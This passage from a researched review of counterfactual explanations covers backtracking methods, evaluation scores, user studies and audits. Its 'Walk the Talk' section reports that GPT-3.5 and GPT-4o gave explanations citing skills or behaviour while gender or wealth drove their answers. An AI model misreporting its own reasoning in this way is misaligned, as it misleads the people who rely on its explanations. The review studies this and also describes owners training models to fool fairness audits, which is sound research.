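| BRACE, λ = 1.2 | 24 | $3,736 | 33.3 |
| DeepBC | 27.2 | $2,727 | 35.7 |

The first two methods agree because the repayment period comes last in the causal graph, so forcing it to change affects no other feature. Fatemi and colleagues prefer BRACE because it stays closer to the woman's original monthly payment of about $90. With λ = 1.2, BRACE raises the payment by 25%, compared with 46% for the first two methods. DeepBC stays closer still, with a payment 15% below the original, but she would have to be three years older. The size of a monthly payment indicates how practical the advice is but gives little information about which features the classifier uses.

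de Aguas and Jullum (2026), in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, object that ordinary backtracking lets too much vary. Their proposal requires the user to list the background factors that may change, which they call the scope, and holds all the others at their actual values. A separate rule says how plausible each change within the scope is.

With only *u* in scope, the loan applicant's explanation is £5,000 more savings. With only *q* in scope, it is £5,000 more income and £2,500 more savings. Allowing both gives the mixture from the unrestricted search. For the lender whose model uses only savings, restricting the scope to *u* removes the change in income that the model ignores, but restricting it to *q* leads to the misleading statement about £10,000 of income. The user would already have to know something about the lender's model to choose the better scope.

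A scope can also be too narrow to allow any explanation. The third lender's score depends only on *u*, so no change in *q* can get the applicant approved. de Aguas and Jullum show that, under a mild condition on the plausibility rule, adding factors to a scope never removes an outcome that was possible before. They also warn that holding a background factor fixed is different from holding a feature fixed. Savings still rise with income if *u* stays the same.

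The methods differ as much in what they take as known as in what they minimise.

| Method | What it minimises | What the user must know or assume |
|---|---|---|
| Karimi and colleagues | cost of the forced changes | every causal equation, and a cost for each change |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | implausibility of the new background, given the old one | how background factors produce the features, and a rule for comparing backgrounds |
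| Kladny and colleagues | distance between background factors | the causal graph, invertible equations learned from data, and no hidden common causes |
| Fatemi and colleagues | distance between features plus λ times distance between background factors | every causal equation, all invertible, no hidden common causes, and a value for λ |
| de Aguas and Jullum | implausibility of changes to the listed factors | the equations or a fitted generative model, the list, and a rule for comparing backgrounds |

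Data can help estimate the equations, but de Aguas and Jullum note that observations do not generally determine how to pair an actual background with a counterfactual one. Each backtracking method therefore uses a distance that somebody chose.

### Changing one concept in a question

Researchers who study language models also have to decide whether changing one property of a text should change the other properties it affects. Here, a concept is a nameable property of a text, such as a job applicant's gender, and its causal effect is the difference that changing it makes to the model's output.

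In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) measure direct effects by changing one concept in a question, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the model's answers. In one example, GPT-3.5 was asked to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, and it chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, now a woman, in 70% of trials. Its explanations often cited age, skills and character but never gender.

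They define the effect of a concept *C* on the answer to a question *x* as

$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|} \sum_{c' \in \mathbb{C}'} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

Here ℂ′ is the set of alternative values for the concept, and *x*<sub>c→c′</sub> is the question with only that concept changed. *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the answer probabilities shift. The faithfulness score is the correlation between each concept's effect and how often the model's explanations cite it as an influence, so the score is high when explanations cite the concepts that have large effects.

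GPT-4o listed the concepts and wrote the altered questions. Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 questions designed to elicit social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, and collected 50 answers to each version of a question. The ranges in the table are 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
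| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models with confidence, but individual cases are informative. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asked who was incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that the question was ambiguous and this could not be determined. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help with measurements. The men's wealth had an effect of 0.64 on its answers and their behavior had an effect of 0.03, but its explanations always cited their behavior and never their wealth.

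Matton and colleagues chose direct effects because they expect an explanation to cite what directly influenced the answer, not the causes of those influences. For the savings-only lender, their design would correctly give income an effect of zero.

Holding everything else fixed can hide a concept's influence when other concepts carry the same information. Suppose a CV mentions both a women's college and a women's football team. Removing either one alone might leave a biased model's answer unchanged, so neither would appear to matter. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails with correlated concepts and suggest changing several at once.

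### Letting the change spread through a text

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, measure total effects. They wrote structural causal models for three tasks: judging job applicants from personal statements, detecting a disease from a patient's description, and predicting whether a nurse will experience violence at work. Each text comes from the following process:

1. The equations produce a value for every concept, such as gender, education and work experience.
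2. GPT-4o writes a text from those values, a template and a set of personal details. It uses no randomness, so the same inputs always give the same text.
3. To make a counterfactual, the researchers force one concept to change and recompute the concepts that depend on it.
4. GPT-4o writes the text again with the same template and personal details.

The effect of the change on a model *f* is then *f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*), where *f* outputs a probability for each class. Averaging this difference over many texts gives the causal concept effect for the whole dataset. Because the researchers wrote the equations, they know the correct counterfactual for each text, which nobody knows for real-world texts.

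The benchmark has between 932 and 1,317 pairs of texts for each task, mostly 300 to 350 words long. Toker and colleagues used it to test how well eight explanation methods estimate the effects on five models. Five of the methods use matching. They search existing texts for the one most similar to the original that has the new value of the concept, and use it as the counterfactual. These five differ only in how they measure similarity, so the results directly compare five distances.

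The error in the table is the average gap between the estimated and true effects, so lower is better. The last column is the share of comparisons in which the method correctly identifies which of two concept changes has the larger effect on a class's probability. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

| How the method finds a counterfactual | Error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| nearest text, by an encoder trained on the same task | 0.34 | 74% |
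| nearest text, by predicted probabilities of all concepts | 0.44 | 69% |
| matching text, by predicted concept values | 0.45 | 69% |
| nearest text, by a general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 65% |
| nearest text, by an encoder with no training on the task | 0.51 | 64% |
| a language model edits the original text | 0.55 | 49% |

The best distance came from an encoder trained to predict the same label that the explained models predict. Its advantage was greatest for DeBERTa, which is also an encoder trained to predict that label, and the distance's error there was 0.16. For GPT-4o, which had no such training, the error was 0.48, compared with 0.53 for the general sentence encoder. A distance in another model's representation therefore seems to work best when the two models have learned similar things.

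Editing by a language model came last of these six, although it had beaten matching on CEBaB, an older benchmark of restaurant reviews. People wrote the counterfactuals in CEBaB by editing the original reviews. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well there because they edit texts much as people do. The benchmarks also differ in text length and in the complexity of their causal graphs, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. But it shows that a method can look faithful or unfaithful depending on how the benchmark's designers made their reference counterfactuals.

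The benchmark also measures how strongly the explained models respond to each concept. These are the results for gender when the models judge job applicants. The last row shows the effect of gender on the correct label, according to the researchers' equations.

| Model | Effect of changing gender |
|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.432 |
| T5 | 0.398 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.361 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.283 |
| GPT-4o | 0.208 |
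| Correct label | 0.369 |

The first three models were trained on the generated texts, and their responses are close to the effect on the correct label. Toker and colleagues attribute the weaker responses of Llama and GPT-4o to later training that makes models less sensitive to demographic information.

Gender in this task is like income for the savings-only lender, because it affects the correct label only through other concepts, such as education and work experience. A model that used only those concepts would still respond when the researchers changed gender, because the concepts would change too. Qwen could therefore have a response of 0.361 while ignoring gender completely, and GPT-4o's response could be weaker partly because it gives less weight to experience.

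Toker and colleagues rightly say that their equations do not need to match the real world, because they are measuring effects on the explained model. These effects are real, but each one also depends on how the equations carry a change in one variable to the others. If an employer wants to know whether candidates would fare differently if their gender, and everything it affected in their careers, had been different, the total effect is the right measure. Someone who wants to know whether the model uses gender itself needs the direct effect. The same benchmark could measure it if GPT-4o rewrote each statement to change the gender but keep the original education and experience.

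## What the usual evaluation scores measure

Researchers who propose a new search for counterfactuals usually compare it with older ones on a handful of automatic scores. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications on scoring explanations of all kinds and sorted the scores into 41 groups. Most of the scores used for counterfactuals have a distance built in, so they are a poor way to choose between distances.

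### The distance inside each score

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) defines seven common scores. The last column of the table lists the assumption behind each score.

| Score | What it computes | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | number of features that differ between *x* and *x*′ | L0 distance |
| Proximity | sum of the changes, Σ\|*x*<sub>k</sub> − *x*′<sub>k</sub>\| | L1 distance and a choice of units |
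| Closeness to data | average distance from *x*′ to its five nearest training examples | L1 distance and a dataset |
| Trust score | distance to the nearest examples of any other class, divided by distance to those of the new class | L1 distance and a labelled dataset |
| Diversity | how independent the changed features are of each other in the data | the data's correlations |
| Oracle score | explained model's probability for the new class, times a second model's | the second model's decision boundary |
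| Completeness | share of the model's most important features, weighted by importance, that changed | a weighted count of changed features |

Completeness takes its importance values φ from SHAP, a method that divides the gap between a model's output and its average output among the features:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_{k \in C \cap T} |\phi_k|}{\sum_{k \in T} |\phi_k|}$$

*C* is the set of changed features and *T* the set of the most important ones, usually the top five.

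We can try some of these scores on the loan model. Suppose again that every applicant's savings equal £5,000 plus half their income, and that applicants are closely spaced along this line. Their average income is £30,000, so their average savings are £20,000. Each change below brings the applicant at (1, 1) to a model score of exactly 4. Lower is better in every column except completeness.

| Change | Search that finds it | Sparsity | Proximity | Closeness to data | Completeness |
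|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| savings +£5,000 | L1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| income +£2,000, savings +£4,000 | L2 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 100% |
| income +£5,000, savings +£2,500 | autoencoder | 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 100% |
| income +£10,000 | L0 (tied) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

The L1 search scores best on proximity, and would do so for any model, because it looks for the valid input with the smallest L1 distance. If proximity were measured by L2 distance, the L2 search would score best instead. The autoencoder search scores best on closeness to data because it can return only points on the line. Such a score shows that a search works as designed, but it is not evidence that the search uses the right distance.

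If past decisions followed the loan model, the trust score is 1.5 for the change in income and 0.67 for the change in savings. The change in savings scores lower, even though the model gives savings twice the weight of income, because an applicant with £10,000 of income and £15,000 of savings is nearer to refused applicants than to approved ones.

Completeness comes closest to measuring what the model relies on. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the applicant's difference from the average. That gives −2 for income and −2 for savings, so each counts for half. But completeness doesn't depend on the size of a change or whether it was needed. Adding a penny of income to the first row would raise its completeness from 50% to 100%. And if the applicant's savings had been exactly average, the SHAP value for savings would be zero, and an explanation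 could leave savings out without lowering its completeness.

Researchers sometimes train a method directly on the evaluation score. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) compares methods by how often another classifier detects the intended change of diagnosis. One of these methods received extra training guided by that kind of score, and it scored considerably lower without it.

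### Good marks for invisible changes

Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, tested the scores by comparing three methods on images: the search of Wachter and colleagues, a search that steers towards a typical member of the target class, and a generative method that makes larger but more recognisable changes. Some of their results for handwritten digits follow, with distance measured as L1 plus L2. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares a network's activations on the counterfactuals with its activations on real images, and lower is better.

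| Method | Distance | FID | Second classifier agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 16 | 50 | 73% |
| Typical-member search | 43 | 308 | 38% |
| Generative | 99 | 91 | 93% |

The search of Wachter and colleagues ranked first on both distance and FID, although its digits were hard to recognise as the target class. One altered 7 that still looked like a 7 had about a tenth of the distance of another that had become a convincing 9. An almost black image scored better than a legible 8 on IM2, which compares how two autoencoders reconstruct the image. On photographs of faces, by contrast, the generative method ranked first on FID, but the three methods scored almost the same on IM2 and a related measure.

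The paper acknowledges a flaw in the comparison. The generative method explained its own network and the other two explained a different one, so some of the differences may come from the networks. The individual images are better evidence, since anyone can look at them.

Hvilshøj and colleagues proposed two replacements. The label variation score uses a separate classifier *o*<sub>l</sub> for each label *l* and measures how far its output shifts between the original and the counterfactual:

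$$\text{LVS}_l = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} d_{\text{JS}}\big(o_l(x) \,\|\, o_l(x')\big)$$

*d*<sub>JS</sub> is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the model being explained detects make-up, the shift should be large for "make-up", perhaps also for "lipstick", and small for "smiling". The score needs data with several labels, and it can't detect a change in anything unlabelled.

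Hvilshøj and colleagues tested the score on digits that they had labelled at random, with a few corner pixels coloured to match each label. Only those pixels could help a network predict the label. According to the score, the generative method changed only the corner pixels, while the other two methods also altered the digits. The researchers count altering the digits as a mistake, but it is one only if the network ignores the digits. The way they built the data makes that likely but doesn't guarantee it.

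For data with a single label, they proposed the simpler oracle score. Like the non-adversarial rate, it is the share of counterfactuals on which the explained model and a second classifier, the oracle, agree. They admit that an attack might fool both models. The score is also unstable. When they rescaled the pixel values and retrained the scoring models, the score for the same counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' search fell from 73% to 48%.

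### Asking a second classifier

Many researchers later used the oracle score, in several versions. *Causal Generative Explainers using Counterfactual Inference* (2024) applies it to handwritten digits. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* adapts it to models that output a number by averaging the gap between the two models' predictions. It treats a small gap as a sign that the counterfactuals are "model-independent", even though each counterfactual explains only one of the models.

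Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, call the original score unfit for purpose because it rewards agreement on any class. If a search fails to turn a cheetah into a leopard and both classifiers still label the image "cheetah", that counts as a success. They instead report how often each of several oracles assigns the image to the target class. Their objection applies only when failed searches are scored, and Hvilshøj and colleagues had scored only counterfactuals that already changed the first classifier's output.

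Väth and colleagues applied this to well-known classifiers of ordinary photographs. Four of these, none adversarially trained in the usual way, put 90–99% of their own counterfactuals in the target class, but the oracles put only 28–64% there. For a classifier trained to resist attacks, the oracles put 66–76% there. Väth and colleagues attribute the low figures to the classifiers rather than the explanations. They conclude that most of the classifiers rely on features that have little to do with the class, which a user ought to know. Others would read the same figures as a sign of bad explanations, and the figures alone are not enough to determine which reading is right.

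Väth and colleagues also tested a network with random weights. It classified none of its counterfactuals as the target class, but the oracles classified 14–23% of them that way. The method used directions from a robust classifier to keep its changes meaningful, and without them the oracle figures fell to 0–4%. Content from a helper classifier can therefore raise an oracle score even when it has nothing to do with the model being explained.

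Väth and colleagues also replaced pixel distances with LPIPS, which compares activations in another pretrained network. By this measure, the robust classifier's counterfactuals were the furthest from their originals, so a score that rewarded closeness would have ranked them last, even though the oracles agreed with them most.

The score also depends on which classifier is used as the oracle. The chest X-ray study ran one method's images through six independently trained classifiers. The share of cases in which the method had changed the finding of effusion (fluid around the lungs) ranged from 32.0% to 47.2%, and more accurate classifiers tended to give higher figures.

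### What people's answers measure

Asking people to rate counterfactuals avoids the need for the second classifier. Liedeker and colleagues had 167 people judge 85 counterfactuals about whether a mushroom is poisonous, how obese a person is and whether a patient has heart disease. All the counterfactuals came from one search method, applied to one kind of tree-based model. Participants used a four-point scale to judge whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of answers, which Liedeker and colleagues averaged into a single quality rating.

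Over all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score had a clear correlation with the ratings, and it was modest (0.307). The other six correlations were all below 0.1 in size. The results also differed between datasets:

- **Mushrooms.** Sparsity, diversity, proximity and closeness to data had correlations of −0.38 to −0.64 with several of the ratings. The researchers conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes.
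- **Obesity.** Diversity, the trust score and completeness had correlations of 0.37 to 0.52 with several ratings, which they interpret as a preference for fuller explanations.
- **Heart disease.** No correlation was statistically significant.

The interpretations are less certain than the numbers. The paper describes a scale on which 1 means "definitely yes" and 4 means "definitely no", and doesn't mention reversing it. If the scale wasn't reversed, the preferences are the opposite of those reported. With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. Combining scores didn't help much. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of predictive model, and even the best kind did worse on average than always guessing the mean rating.

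None of this shows whether the scores measure faithfulness, because the ratings don't measure it. Participants couldn't find out what the model relied on, so they could judge only whether an explanation made sense given what they already believed about mushrooms or heart disease. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that when an explanation looks strange, people can't tell whether the explanation or the model is wrong.

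Learning is a harder test than rating, since people have to act on what they understood. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) had people play an online game feeding a pack of aliens. In each of 12 rounds, players chose up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a decision tree determined whether the pack grew or shrank. The tree was trained on data with a hidden rule, under which more of plant 2 made the pack grow, but only when combined with one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four of plant 5.

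After every second round, players saw a choice that would have given them a better result. One group saw the closest such choice, while the other saw a "plausible" counterfactual, which had to come from the tree's training data and was often further from what the player had done. The analysis covered 74 players.

The group shown the closest counterfactuals had significantly larger packs in the last two rounds, although Kuhl and colleagues had expected plausible counterfactuals to teach better. The groups did not differ in how quickly they decided or how useful they found the feedback. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that people may find a choice much like their own more natural and easier to absorb.

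Pack size measures how well people can use feedback to get a better result, which is what matters for advice. But a player can keep adjusting the last choice as suggested without working out the rule. When the researchers asked which plants mattered, players shown plausible counterfactuals got 3.2 out of five right on average, and those shown the closest ones got 2.9, where guessing would give 2.5. Only the first figure was reliably better than guessing, though the gap between the groups could easily be chance. These answers come nearer to measuring faithfulness than pack size does, because they show whether players know what the outcome depends on. They also depend on the players' memory and attention.

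### Models trained to pass the test

A model's owner can also make scores misleading on purpose. One way to check a lender for discrimination is to find a counterfactual for every refused applicant and compare the average distance for men and women. If women need much larger changes, the lender looks unfair. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed that an owner can train a model to pass this check while still favouring one group.

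"Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated" trains networks on data about credit applicants and violent crime in US communities, and tests them with four searches that improve a counterfactual step by step. In most cases, the average distance to a counterfactual is similar for the favoured group and the other group. But after a small, specific change to an input, such as changing age by half a year, the same search finds a much nearer counterfactual. A model owner who knew about the change could apply it only for members of the favoured group.

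On the crime data, the search method of Wachter and colleagues found counterfactuals at an average distance of 35.7 for mainly black communities and 35.3 for the others. The secret change reduced the distance for the others to 1.8. Across the four search methods and two datasets, the change reduced the distance by a factor of 1.8 to 20. The manipulated networks were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones, and their counterfactuals looked about as realistic.

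This works because such a search can get stuck at a local optimum. Training shaped the network so that a search from the original input would stop far away, although nearer valid inputs existed. A search guaranteed to find the minimum would have shown that the reported counterfactuals were not the nearest ones. By contrast, Baron's dishonest bank rigs the distance itself by making any change to race count as enormous, so even a perfect search would not reveal the bias.

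If an auditor always uses the same distance and a known search method, the owner can train a model to fool that audit. Slack and colleagues found that this was harder when the search started from a randomly perturbed copy of the input. Even for a network trained with that start, the hidden advantage shrank to a factor of 1.2, and the network's accuracy fell from about 81% to 75%. Using fewer features or a smaller network also helped. They didn't test an audit with several distances at once, but it would at least make the owner satisfy all of them. Even when a model passes without deception, equal average distances don't show that it ignores race or sex.

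### Properties that cannot hold together

A perfect search would remove this loophole, but some limits apply however good the search is. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, published in February 2026, sets out nine properties that an explainer might have and proves which of them can hold together. Four matter most here:

- **Success.** Every question gets at least one explanation.
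- **Novelty.** The explanation consists only of values that the original input lacks.
- **Weak validity.** Putting those values into the original input, with the rest unchanged, changes the output.
- **Strong validity.** Every input with those values gets a different output from the original one.

For the loan applicant, savings of £15,000 are weakly valid, because they lead to approval at the present income. Savings of £20,000 are strongly valid, because the score is then at least 4 at any income of zero or more.

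No explainer can combine success, novelty and strong validity for every classifier. Suppose a lender approves anyone who ticks exactly one of two boxes, and an applicant has ticked neither. Ticking just one box would lead to approval, but neither tick guarantees it, because the applicant might tick the other box too and be refused. An explainer that can only suggest changes that guarantee approval therefore cannot give this applicant an explanation.

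The paper proves seven such conflicts. Another is that an explainer can't always give everyone with the same outcome the same explanation if that explanation must also be non-empty and contain only values that each person doesn't already have.

The compatible properties lead to five types of counterfactual. The types differ in whether they identify existing values whose removal would change the output or new values that would change it, and in whether they cover a whole class or a single input. Every explainer that picks the nearest valid input produces the same type, whatever distance it uses, and that type offers only weak validity. Switching from L1 to a causal distance may change which feature an applicant is told about, but it can't provide a guarantee in every case.

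The properties also do little to separate good distances from bad ones. Success, novelty and weak validity hold even for Baron's dishonest bank, because none of them requires an explanation to mention the features that matter most.

### A model whose mechanism is already known

Faithfulness scores for other kinds of explanation also conflict. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) studied explanations that select or rank the features behind an output. They showed that any two of three published criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

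Two of these criteria are sufficiency, which measures whether the selected features are enough to keep the output, and comprehensiveness, which measures whether deleting them weakens it. Suppose an applicant has two guarantors, either of whom is enough for approval, and a steady job that adds slightly to the score. An explanation that names one guarantor does better on sufficiency, but one that names the job does better on comprehensiveness, because deleting one guarantor changes nothing while the other remains.

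Shanklin and colleagues trace such conflicts to three choices: what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons test that claim, and how to combine the results. They add that a similar analysis may apply to counterfactuals.

It does seem to fit the four changes to the loan application in the table above. If we take each one to mean that the same change would work for anyone with a score of at least 3, all four are right, because each adds exactly one point. If we take each to mean that the model ignores the features it leaves unchanged, both single-feature changes are wrong. If we take each to mean that the feature with the larger change has the larger weight, the L1 and L2 results are right and the other two are wrong.

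We can check these claims only because we have the loan model's formula. A faithfulness score also needs knowledge of the model's mechanism from a source other than the explanations being scored. For a neural network, planted features like those in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* can provide this knowledge, once researchers have confirmed that the network relies on them. LIBERTy's designers know how its data arose, but that does not establish what a network does with the data. Where nobody knows the mechanism, a score has to use a substitute, such as the distance to typical samples in ECCCo's unfaithfulness score.

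When the mechanisms are known, a score doesn't need a distance. One test uses the loan model and the lender that approves any income of at least £15,000. Someone who knows both rules sees the two explanations for the same refused applicant and says which belongs to which lender. The L1 search reports £5,000 more savings for the loan model and £5,000 more income for the other lender, so the answer is easy. The autoencoder search reports the same counterfactual applicant for both, so they can only guess. But the test detects only differences between these two lenders. If both also penalised older applicants in the same way, explanations that never mentioned age could still get full marks.
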